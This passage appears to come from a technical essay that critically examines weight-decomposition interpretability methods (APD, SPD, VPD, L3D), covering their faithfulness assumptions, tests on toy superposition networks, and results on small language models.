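Multiplying each piece by $\tfrac23$ makes the sum right, but the first piece alone then returns only two thirds of $v_1$, and the other two have to supply the rest. Without this scaling, the excess grows with the number of features. For example, 100 evenly spread directions in the plane would give 50 times the identity.

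These three mechanisms fail even the weak requirement from before, so the faithfulness loss isn't really the problem here. The three vectors add up to zero, so any matrix that sends $v_2$ and $v_3$ to zero also sends $v_1$ to zero, and no weights can run the first mechanism alone. The matrix applies one linear map to everything it receives, so a decomposition that keeps it as a single component describes it correctly.

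Splitting the matrix into rank-one pieces gains almost nothing, because each piece is still active on almost every feature. In two dimensions, a rank-one piece is inactive only on inputs perpendicular to its input direction. With 100 different feature directions, each of the two pieces is therefore inactive on at most one, so at least 198 of the 200 combinations of feature and piece are active.

Now change the network so that a matrix $R$, whose rows are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, reads the same inputs and passes the result to a ReLU. On the input $v_1$, this gives

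$$R\,v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can split $R$ into three pieces, one for each row, that sum exactly to $R$. Removing the second and third pieces, partly or wholly, moves the two values of $-0.5$ towards zero, but the ReLU still outputs zero. So each input needs only one piece, although there are three pieces and $R$ has only rank two. Without the ReLU, the same removals would change the output.

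This answers two parts of the complaint. A decomposition can contain more pieces than a matrix has dimensions, and it need not be either an exact basis or the whole map. Although SPD splits each matrix separately, its output losses depend on the whole network, so a nonlinearity later in the network can allow a finer split.

Overlapping mechanisms also need not sum to more than the network's weights. A weight of 5 can be 3 from one mechanism and 2 from another, so both use the weight without any double counting. Circuits share weights this way in the superposition constructions.

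The number of circuits does have a limit. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing $m'$ features takes at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ weights and $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need at least about 20 million weights and 4,500 neurons. So circuits can far outnumber neurons, but the number of weights must grow faster than the number of features.

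It is still unclear how trained language models use the matrices that come after their neurons. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, and part of that total reaches the final output without passing through another neuron. The matrices that write to the total therefore partly resemble the plain identity case. One view is that a good decomposition should still separate what each circuit writes. The opposing view is that writing each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise, so a network that computes in superposition does better to use the output matrix as one global map, and a decomposition should represent it as one map. The answer depends on what training does and on whether the interference between features is just noise or is structured in a way that helps the network, which the algebra can't determine.

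### Directions that need not sum to anything

Requiring components to sum to a network's weights might impose a false structure. One way to check is to look for mechanisms in the weights without that requirement. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) do this in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead of the weights.

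For each input $x$, L3D picks another input $x'$ at random and measures the distance $D$ between the two outputs. It then computes how that distance would change if one nudged the weights while holding the second output fixed:

$$g(x) = \nabla_\theta\, D\big(f(x,\theta),\, f(x',\theta^*)\big)\Big|_{\theta = \theta^*} .$$

This gradient has one entry for every weight. L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space and trains them so that a few suffice to rebuild each gradient. One learned matrix, $V^{\text{in}}$, converts the gradient into a strength for each direction. A filter $\Lambda$ keeps the strongest (the top 10% over a batch, in the published runs), and a second matrix $V^{\text{out}}$, whose columns are the directions, converts them back:

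$$g(x) \approx V^{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V^{\text{in}}\, g(x) .$$

L3D's only loss is the relative error of this reconstruction, so it doesn't train the directions to sum to the weights. Their unweighted sum would be meaningless, because L3D rescales each direction to length one after every update and is as likely to find a direction as its opposite.

L3D doesn't need weight linearity because it works with small changes. To first order, the effects of small weight changes add up in any network. Removing a mechanism is a large change, so its effects are no longer guaranteed to add up. Chrisman and colleagues could switch a computation off completely in the toy model of superposition by moving far enough along its direction, but they say that this is less straightforward in networks with more complex loss landscapes.

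On the five-input version of that model, L3D found one direction per input, nearly parallel to the network's encoding of that input. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues relate to interference between inputs that are active together. APD and SPD, which require components to sum to the weights, find the same five mechanisms, so here at least the mechanisms aren't an artefact of that requirement. This is an easy case, however, because each weight in the network matters to only one circuit, as the L3D paper notes, so the circuits sum to the weights automatically.

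A second, more revealing network has ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, and its circuits have to share weights. Each output is a weighted combination of all the inputs, with coefficients between 0 and 3. L3D again found one direction per input, this time with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read off from the directions matched the true ones well ($r^2 = 0.92$).

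There is reason to doubt that these ten circuits sum to the network, because of the second matrix, which turns hidden activations into outputs. Suppose each circuit's part of that matrix acts only on the hidden direction that the circuit's own input occupies, at full strength. Ten such parts in a five-dimensional space sum, on average over directions, to twice the matrix, for the same reason that three parts in the plane summed to 1.5 times the identity. The coefficients are positive, so the output ReLUs are probably on most of the time and remove little of the excess. A method that requires its components to sum to the weights might then return the second matrix as one map, whereas L3D reports ten circuits.

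This is a calculation, but one could test it experimentally by fitting a scale factor to each L3D direction and checking whether the scaled directions sum to the weights. Each scaled direction would also have to perform its own function with the others removed. The pieces scaled by $\tfrac23$ summed to the weights but didn't meet this second condition.

A third experiment used a deeper network, with four hidden layers, that squares each of its five inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, and when Chrisman and colleagues moved them along several directions at once, the effects were mostly independent. This mildly supports additivity beyond infinitesimal steps. But the reconstruction error was 32%, probably in large part because the filter kept fewer than one direction per input on average.

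The results on real models are less informative. The error was 40% with 100 directions for one attention block of an eight-million-parameter language model. Chrisman and colleagues found most of the directions interpretable, for example as detectors of common phrases, but describe these results as primarily qualitative.

L3D also assumes that each circuit is active on only some inputs. The L3D paper asks whether a circuit that matters to every output, and supports the more specific circuits, should count as part of a decomposition. The shared weight $v$ in the constructed network with three routes is such a circuit, and without it as a separate component, the routes did not add up to the network's weights.

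## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

In a small enough network, researchers can work out in advance which components would be right and then check whether a method finds them. Most of the evidence for APD and SPD comes from tests like this, on the following networks:

| Network | Task | Size | Supposed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | Restore 5 inputs (or 40) | 2 hidden dimensions (or 10) | One per input |
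| The same with an identity matrix added | The same | An extra 2 × 2 matrix (or 10 × 10) | One per input, plus the whole identity matrix |
| Compressed computation | Compute 100 functions | 50 neurons in one layer | One per function |
| Cross-layer version | Compute 100 functions (or 102) | Two layers of 25 neurons (or three of 17) | One per function, spread over the layers |
| Handwritten network | Draw four curves, each with its own switch | 40 neurons in two layers | One per curve |

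If a method returns the wrong components and they still sum to the network's weights, that is direct evidence that the faithfulness constraint doesn't guarantee the right ones. So for every failure we need to know whether the components summed to the weights, which the papers often don't report.

### Squeezing inputs through a narrow layer

The toy model of superposition computes

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

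and its training rewards it for making $\hat{x}$ equal to $x$. Each input is non-zero only 5% of the time. When a single input is on, only its own column of $W$ carries a signal, and the bias and the ReLU suppress the small unwanted values at the other outputs. Deleting the other columns therefore changes almost nothing, which makes the columns good candidates for the true mechanisms.

Braun and colleagues observe that APD's components were too short but still summed to $W$. This is the only failure in these tests where a paper states that the sum was correct. It is a mild failure, since the components were only modestly wrong in size and showed no sign of a lookup table or of large cancelling pairs.

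APD nearly failed on the smaller version of the network. Braun and colleagues call training in this setting very brittle, and they got their result only by computing attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original one, which didn't help in other settings. They suspect that five inputs in two dimensions interfere too much. SPD, by contrast, matched the columns of both networks in direction (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and length across different random seeds.

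### A matrix that should stay whole

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues made the problem harder by inserting an identity matrix $I$ in the middle:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

The new matrix passes everything through unchanged, so it should be a single component that is used on almost every input. SPD's pieces have rank one, so it needs two to build a 2 × 2 identity. With the five columns, that makes seven pieces, or 50 for the larger network (40 for the columns and 10 for the identity). SPD found exactly that many pieces of notable size in each network. The columns again had a similarity of 1.000, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model, though the paper doesn't describe the wrong ones or report whether they summed correctly.

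The identity matrix was included to test for feature splitting. Methods that decompose activations, such as transcoders, tend to find ever finer features as they are allowed more of them, even if the layer does something very simple. Braun and colleagues argue that weight decomposition is immune to this, because if a linear map were split into ever more components, they would no longer sum to the original weights. The SPD paper repeats this argument, and the result agrees with the argument's conclusion.

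However, the argument doesn't hold. As the example with three directions 120 degrees apart showed, suitably scaled pieces can sum exactly to the identity even when they outnumber its dimensions, so requiring pieces to sum to the matrix doesn't limit how finely it can be split. The drawback of a finer split is that it requires more active pieces on nearly every input. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give a different reason for weight decomposition to avoid feature splitting, one that doesn't depend on the sum. They say it must be possible to remove the unneeded components in any combination.

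### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The compressed-computation network has 100 inputs, each non-zero 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. Its training target for each one is

$$y_i = x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i).$$

A fixed random matrix $W_E$ assigns every input its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The 50 neurons read from this space through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and write back to it through $W_{\text{out}}$, and a final matrix $W_U = W_E^\top$ reads off the 100 outputs. The original signal also bypasses the neurons, so they only compute the ReLU part. The trained network spreads every function over several neurons and treats all 100 functions about equally, although the simplest strategy would be to give 50 functions a neuron each and leave out the other 50.

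To compare components with the network, Braun and colleagues calculate how much each neuron contributes to each function. They multiply the strength with which the neuron reads input $i$ by the strength with which it writes to output $i$:

$$\big(W_{U[i,:]}\,W_{\text{out}}\big) \odot \big(W_{\text{in}}\,W_{E[:,i]}\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This gives 50 numbers per function. They then calculate the same numbers from the component that best matches that function.

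For every function, APD found a component that uses the same neurons as the original network, though more weakly. SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 pieces, one per function, which match the original network much more closely than APD's components do. Both papers show the agreement in plots but don't give a single number for it.

Some of SPD's advantage over APD on this measure may come from a difference in how the measure was calculated for each method. For APD, both factors in the product come from a single component, so if each is 10% too small, the product is 19% too small. For SPD, the first factor uses the sum of all the pieces of $W_{\text{out}}$, which the faithfulness loss keeps close to the original. Only the second factor can be too small, so if it is 10% too small, the product is also 10% too small.

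The cross-layer networks do the same task with the neurons spread over two or three layers. With two layers, APD again found components that used the right neurons in both layers, but more of them computed two functions instead of one. Restricting each component to rank one in every matrix almost eliminated this problem. SPD found one group of pieces per function, but the neurons' contributions were all slightly too large. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why, and suggest the settings may have been poor. APD worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers, whereas SPD also worked on a network with three layers and 102 functions. Its results on the cross-layer networks depended on the random seed, but the paper doesn't give a success rate. Neither paper reports how closely the components summed to the weights in the imperfect runs.

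### Removing half of the components at random

Even if one component matches the right neurons, the others may still affect the output. Braun and colleagues tested for this in the compressed-computation network. They switched on one input, kept the component responsible for it, removed a random half of all the components, and compared the output with the original. They did this 10,000 times. As a control, they repeated the test with the responsible component among those removed.

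Removing the component responsible for a response destroyed that response, while removing unrelated components changed the output only slightly. Error on inputs from the training distribution likewise rose a lot in the first case and only a little in the second. The two-layer network showed the same pattern.

Removing a random half of the idle components is a much better test than removing all of them at once. If two idle components cancel each other, a random half will contain exactly one of them in about half of the runs, so a large cancelling pair would be hard to miss. The test exposed a fault: some components also helped compute a second function. When that function was active and the component that helped compute it was in the removed half, the error jumped, so the errors fell into two clusters.

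But there are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose 50 components out of the 99 unrelated ones, and random sampling is unlikely to find the few choices in which many small faults add up. The test also removed each component either completely or not at all, while the stricter condition in the same paper includes partial removal. So the result is decent evidence that APD's components are mostly separate, but weak evidence about the worst case.

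### Two answers for the output matrix

APD and SPD both train their components to sum to the same weights. They decompose $W_{\text{in}}$ similarly but $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 rank-one parts, but nearly all of them are important on every input, so it effectively kept the matrix whole as a single rank-50 component.

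Checking the sum can't settle this disagreement, because the whole matrix trivially passes as a single component, and a split into 100 parts can also be exact. In a simplified case where the matrix acts like an identity on 50 dimensions and the 100 functions correspond to evenly spread directions, the rank-one pieces along these directions, each scaled by $\tfrac12$, sum exactly to the matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because it used a badly chosen number of active components. In the SPD paper they argue, reasonably, that SPD's reconstruction is cleaner, that none of its components partly serve a second function, and that its answer better fits then-unpublished theory on computation in superposition. However, they also write that they were originally unsure what the true mechanisms in $W_{\text{out}}$ were, and that both answers had seemed possible.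 The APD paper had given the answer they now reject. The test therefore had no known answer for this matrix, and the present one rests partly on the output of SPD, the method being tested.

Even if the matrix should stay whole, the 50 individual pieces don't mean anything. They don't line up with any particular directions, and a different set of 50 that sums to the same matrix would do equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues say this doesn't matter because the pieces always act together. That's fair, but it means the test can only confirm the group, which the researchers recognised by eye here. In a network with unknown mechanisms, someone would first have to decide which pieces belong together.

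### Splitting under too strong a penalty

SPD kept the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ whole only when the importance penalty had the right strength. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ counted as important for the same input. When it was too strong, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces, one per function, similar to APD's result. Many of these pieces also had small importances for other functions, the main importances fell far below 1, and the output error was high.

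The idealised matrix from before shows why a strong penalty favours this. In these runs the penalty was the sum of the squared importances. Keeping the matrix whole takes 50 pieces with importance 1, so the penalty is 50. With the 100 half-strength pieces, if the matching piece has importance 1 on any one input and the other 99 have importance 0.1, the penalty is $1 + 99 \times 0.01 \approx 2$. But the output is less accurate, because the matching piece supplies only half of the signal, and the other 99 supply the remaining half only if they are all fully on. With random masks between 0.1 and 1 they average 0.55, so the output is about 22% too small. If the penalty is strong enough, its reduction outweighs this error in the training loss.

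The SPD paper gives no faithfulness loss for these runs, so we don't know whether the components still summed to the network's weights. The split is compatible with an exact sum, so checking the sum might not have revealed the problem. The high output error and low importances did reveal it, and Bushnaq and colleagues list both among their checks for choosing the penalty.

SPD's masks can also go slightly below 0, which may contribute to the splitting. If the mask's lower limit were cut off at 0, it would have no slope below that point, and an importance network that output a negative number would stop learning. SPD therefore lets the lower limit continue below 0 with a slope of 0.01. If the network outputs −10, the lower limit is −0.1, and the mask can be anything from −0.1 to 1.

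A negative mask is harmless if the piece has no effect, since reversing such a piece changes nothing. But the importance penalty treats every negative value as 0, so training can move a mask's floor from 0 to −0.1, lowering its average from 0.5 to 0.45, without increasing the penalty. If a supposedly unused piece does have an effect, training can use this to adjust how much the piece contributes. A matrix split into overlapping pieces may need such an adjustment. The SPD paper doesn't test whether training makes it.

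### Does the network compute a hundred functions?

The compressed-computation network was meant to show that weight decomposition can separate a network's computations even when they outnumber its neurons. In June 2025, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* cast doubt on whether this network performs more computations than it has neurons.

The problem lies in the signal that bypasses the neurons. It passes through $W_E$ and then through $W_E^\top$, and because the 100 random directions overlap a little, it comes out slightly mixed. Training rewards the network for an output of $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the neurons have to produce

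$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + M x, \qquad M = 1 - W_E^\top W_E .$$

The matrix $M$ contains the overlaps, typically about 0.03 each, with random signs. Nobody intended it to be part of the task.

The network's low error had been the main reason to think it computes all 100 functions. Computing 50 perfectly and ignoring the rest would give a mean squared error of $\tfrac1{12}$, or about 0.083, per active input, and the trained network does better, at about 0.06. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that this advantage grows with the size of $M$ and disappears without it. The directions the neurons use also lie mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by $M$. So the network seems to gain its advantage by correcting for the overlaps, not by fitting 100 functions into 50 neurons. How it does this is still partly unknown.

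The supposed answer of one mechanism per function still holds for $W_{\text{in}}$, but it is less impressive. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so for each input there is a direction that responds to that input and to no other. We can therefore write any input matrix, even a random one, as one rank-one piece per input, plus pieces for any part of the matrix that no input reaches. When one input is on, only its own piece has any effect. This is the shortest description whether the neurons compute 100 functions, 50, or nothing sensible.

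Finding these 100 pieces shows that APD and SPD can detect which weights the network uses on which input, even when the pieces outnumber the neurons. It is much weaker evidence that they can separate computations that share neurons. If part of the network's actual task is to apply $M$, which mixes all the inputs, "one mechanism per function" may describe the inputs better than it describes the algorithm.

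A better test case now comes from training the network without the bypassing signal and on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The network then appears to compute all 100 functions with 50 neurons, using five to seven neurons for each. This account comes from analyzing the network by other methods, so we can use it to check whether a decomposition is right.

### Settings chosen with the answer in view

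The right answer for the handwritten network is known because Braun and colleagues set every weight themselves. Each of the four curves approximates a sum of a sine and a cosine with random coefficients, and each has a switch that is on 5% of the time.

APD's outputs matched this network almost perfectly, despite the misplaced weights in its components. The paper doesn't say whether the four components still summed to the original weights. The case therefore tells us more about matching outputs, which clearly wasn't enough, than about the sum. It was also the run in which the faithfulness loss counted for least relative to the others:

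| APD run | Weight of faithfulness | Weight of minimality | Weight of simplicity | Active components per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.211 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Compressed computation | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.28 |
| Cross-layer, two layers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.28 |
| Handwritten | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.222 |

Braun and colleagues report that APD's results depend strongly on how the losses are weighted and, to a lesser extent, on the number of active components. They often needed extensive tuning before APD found the correct solution, though they had fewer of these problems with the larger toy networks. They expect that more uniform settings would have worked about as well. The SPD paper says that APD recovers the true mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

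SPD leaves less to tune, since the losses that compare weights and outputs kept a coefficient of 1 throughout. But the coefficient of its importance penalty ranged from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one, a factor of 600. Bushnaq and colleagues find that SPD is much less sensitive to this coefficient than APD is to its number of active components. They note that any coefficient above zero would work in the ideal case where inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output.

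If researchers adjust the settings until the method finds the correct solution, the test shows that the method can represent the known mechanisms and that training can reach them. It doesn't show that someone who didn't know the solution would have picked the same settings, or would have noticed that a different result was wrong. For example, the APD paper had presented a split much like the hundred-way split of $W_{\text{out}}$ as a success.

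As a partial remedy, the SPD paper suggests inserting a known mechanism into a network whose other mechanisms are unknown. For example, one could insert an identity matrix into a language model and choose settings under which SPD returns it as a single component. This would calibrate SPD on at least one mechanism, though the network's other mechanisms may not resemble it.

### Why small networks are forgiving

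Besides having known mechanisms, small networks are easier to test because they have few combinations of components to check. In the toy model with five inputs, turning on one input leaves four columns idle, and there are only 16 ways to switch those columns on or off. SPD's training used about 164 million masked examples, roughly 33 million of which had exactly one active input. Random masks will have come close to each of the 16 combinations many times, so a fault in any of them would have shown up.

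With 100 functions, the 99 idle pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ allow about $6 \times 10^{29}$ combinations, far too many for the roughly 61 million training examples to cover. SPD still found the expected pieces, so checking every combination evidently isn't necessary when the idle pieces barely interact. This is consistent with Bushnaq and colleagues' experience that random masks were enough in many toy settings and that problems began with language models.

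In the toy networks, researchers can also compare the components with the true ones, so searching for the worst masks is less urgent. When the true components are unknown, they have to rely on robustness to removal instead. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper that no earlier application of SPD had measured whether its components reproduce the output when an adversary chooses what to remove.

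## Tests on language models

Researchers remove components and measure how much the output changes. Because nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, they also look for indirect signs of success, such as agreement between repeated runs.

### A copying circuit and two facts

Researchers already knew roughly how the first transformer decomposed with SPD should work. Christensen and Smith trained a model with two layers, each containing one attention head and no neurons, on sequences of 64 symbols. A special symbol appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model has to predict the symbol that followed its first appearance. In the first layer, the position after the special symbol receives the information that the special symbol came just before it. In the second layer, the last position attends to that position and copies its symbol. Researchers call such a circuit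 an induction head.

SPD started with 100 subcomponents per matrix but used only one in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth. The sixth matrix needs more because it carries the copied symbol and has to distinguish 128 possibilities. The subcomponents used were active mostly at the positions where they are needed for the two steps. The faithfulness error was $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the output error was about $10^{-4}$.

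Even so, the first layer's attention differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, because most positions in the first layer have no active query subcomponent. A head without a query spreads its attention evenly, which doesn't matter if nothing later uses the result. But checking only the sum and the output would not have revealed the difference.

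For GPT-2-small there was no known answer. On the two sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods, SPD ended up with 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP (the block of neurons that follows the attention heads), two were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Christensen and Smith then suppressed these directions in the original model. If $\vec U$ and $\vec V$ are a subcomponent's two vectors, scaled to length one, the edit is

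$$W \;\to\; W - (\vec U^\top W \vec V)\, \vec U \vec V^\top .$$

The edit lowered the probability of the correct sport for the targeted athlete and had little effect on unrelated sentences. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" to a prompt about the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected only the association from athlete to sport.

This is good evidence that the original weights use these directions, but a lookup table could pass the same test. Let $a$ be the activation vector for "Woods", and let the table's entry read the direction $a$ and write the direction $Wa$. The edit then subtracts $Wa$ from the matrix's output on this token, leaving zero. The model therefore loses the association with golf, and the edit affects other names only to the extent that their activations overlap with $a$. $W$ also determines the edit's strength, so the test can't show whether the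 subcomponent had the right size.

Christensen and Smith trained on random masks and on masks equal to the importances, but did not search for the most damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues built VPD partly to include such a search.

### What the subcomponents recover

VPD was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on The Pile, a large collection of texts. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were in use at the end, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. About 205 of them, or 2.1% of those in use, are needed at a single position in a text. The second layer uses 848 subcomponents, and the last uses 3,472.

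Bushnaq and colleagues first measured how well the model predicted text when they kept different parts of the decomposition. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Every row except the first leaves out the remainders.

| What the test run keeps | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
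| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's training after which it had the same loss as the model being tested. The original trained for 100,000 steps. Multiplying each subcomponent by its importance gives a model about as good as the original was after 9,400 steps, or 9.4% of its training. The measure is harsh because the loss falls slowly late in training, so a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.71 means losing 18% of the compute. The damage looks milder in terms of probabilities. A loss of 2.71 means the model gives the right token a typical probability of 1 in 15, and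 a loss of 2.99 means about 1 in 20.

Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, which is 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many (here, 16 million). They caution that the comparison assumes the two models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

The second row shows that the subcomponents come very close to summing to the original weights without the remainders. This faithfulness is not enough, because the loss rises from 2.72 to 2.94 when only the subcomponents of non-zero importance are kept. The roughly 38,700 others together account for that difference of 0.22, even though their zero importance is supposed to mean they can be removed.

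There are at least two explanations. The unused subcomponents may hold weight that belongs in the used ones, as in the one-weight network. Or thousands of them may make real contributions, each too small to outweigh the importance penalty. We can't tell from these losses which explanation is right.

### Removals that wreck the output

In the next test, an adversary chooses masks that are shared across a batch of texts. The test measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's.

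| Steps in the search for bad masks | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. If the original model's uncertainty about the next token is roughly equal to its loss of 2.7, the divergence between the two would be about 8. After 160 steps, the masked model's divergence from the original is far larger than that, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

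So removing some set of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, fully or partly, ruins the output. The subcomponents and remainders still sum exactly to the original weights, so checking the sum would not reveal this problem.

After 20 steps the damage is moderate, and Bushnaq and colleagues are somewhat surprised that the masked model's text isn't entirely nonsensical. They describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. They don't aim for complete robustness but suspect a much more robust decomposition is possible.

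The figure of 40.2 could reflect a real fault or just interference. The earlier calculation with 10,000 circuits suggests a fault, because masks tuned to random interference should do little harm when 65,536 positions share them. However, that calculation assumed that positions are independent and that effects add up, whereas in a deep network a disturbance in an early layer can grow in later ones. One could test this by finding damaging masks on one batch and applying them to new texts. Similar damage there would rule out interference peculiar to the first batch as the explanation.

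### Training without an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues trained this decomposition with adversarial masks. To test the masks' effect, they trained a second decomposition without them and kept the other settings identical. They report that the adversarial loss greatly improves performance, especially when the free numbers $r_c$ in the masks are small, so that the unimportant subcomponents are almost completely removed.

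A calculation suggests why random masks are a weak test here. If 38,700 masks are each uniform between 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.0015, so every random test run has the unimportant subcomponents at about half strength overall. The penalty on the remainder covers the case where they are all fully on. But random masks practically never test the case where nearly all of them are off, which is the case that matters for an explanation naming only the important ones.

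The losses in the first table are consistent with this account. Random masks give a loss of 2.84, close to the midpoint between 2.72 with every subcomponent on and 2.94 with only the important ones on. An adversary can push thousands of masks towards 0 together, so training has to account for that case too.

### An explanation with fourteen parts

Bushnaq and colleagues did not train VPD on the test that runs only the important subcomponents, because a decomposition can easily learn to pass it. Christensen and Smith did train on it, so the low output error on their copying task is weaker evidence than it looks.

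A case study in the VPD paper shows how misleading the test can be. Given the prompt `<u,v`, the original model assigns `>` a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that accounts for this prediction. When they required only that the set work with everything else removed, they found one with 14 subcomponents. This set predicts `>` correctly on its own, but fails completely when an adversary can switch some of the other subcomponents back on.

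Searching with adversarial masks gave a much larger set, which included subcomponents from the attention output of the second layer. Removing these from the original model cuts the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. Removing them from the larger set under adversarial masks lowers it similarly, to 0.021. But if we switch off everything except the important subcomponents, removing the attention subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1.000, so this test makes them look unnecessary even though the prediction depends on them.

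Removing two of the small set's subcomponents from the original model lowers the probability to 0.046, so the set contains real parts of the computation, though it omits others. Bushnaq and colleagues say in their post about the work that this experience casts some doubt on the subnetworks that other methods find.

### Replacing several layers at once

In another comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether a replacement for one layer depends on errors in the others. They replaced the model's four MLPs with sparse versions, built either from VPD's subcomponents or from transcoders trained on the model's final output. Each replacement received either the original activations or activations that the earlier replacements had altered.

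Transcoders added as little as 0.18 to the loss under the conditions they were trained for, but the same kinds of transcoder added between 1.6 and 3.5 under the other conditions. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors. VPD added between 0.32 and 0.42 in every case, including when only one MLP was replaced at a time.

This is evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a layer's replacement works only alongside particular errors elsewhere. But VPD's training already masks random selections of matrices, so the test is close to what the decomposition was trained on. The test also leaves out all the unimportant subcomponents together, so it can't detect ones that cancel each other out.

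### Different runs, different pieces

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms and a method reliably finds it, repeated runs should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another run, then averaged these similarities. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
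|---|---|
| VPD, vectors $\vec U$ | 0.48 |
| VPD, vectors $\vec V$ | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The agreement is far better than chance, but a similarity of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. The pieces differ considerably between runs, even though every run's subcomponents and remainders sum to the same weights. The ambiguity shown in the algebra therefore also occurs in a trained language model. The similarity is an average, so some subcomponents may recur almost exactly while others have no counterpart.

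Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They think a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions, in which case two decompositions could disagree without either being wrong. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because singular value decomposition also returns the same pieces every time (unless singular values coincide), and those pieces needn't be mechanisms.

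Grouping the subcomponents into larger components raises the similarity only to 0.32, and how best to group them is a separate question. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition losses fixed and varied only the grouping measure. On a toy network with known mechanisms, grouping subcomponents that are important together worked better than using a measure based on output gradients, which had been predicted to work best.

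### More room, but no more pieces

If VPD's decomposition were a partial lookup table, it should use more subcomponents when more are available. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use, counted slightly differently from before, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The output error and the number in use per position also stayed about the same. The transcoders in the comparison used nearly all the features they were allowed.

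The stable count is the best of the indirect evidence because it makes a specific failure less likely, the splitting of general mechanisms into memorised cases. If VPD were doing this, it should have split them further when given room for more components. But a stable count doesn't show that the components are the network's mechanisms. Singular value decomposition would also return the same number of components however much room it had, though it would probably need far more of them on each input.

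A second check is harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the share of pieces in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a larger one, which would suggest splitting. It was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But a match required a similarity above 0.5 between output vectors, and VPD's output vectors reach only 0.48 on average between runs of the same size, so many VPD pieces may have had no match at all.

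The work on VPD also explains much of the splitting that SPD had shown on toy networks when the importance penalty was too strong. Most of the splitting disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues kept the masks from falling below 0 while still letting gradients through.

### Pieces that make sense

Many subcomponents are easy to describe. In the second layer, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to newlines and the ends of texts. To test this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several text examples on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder, which guessing would do 20% of the time. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations and better than those trained on the final output.

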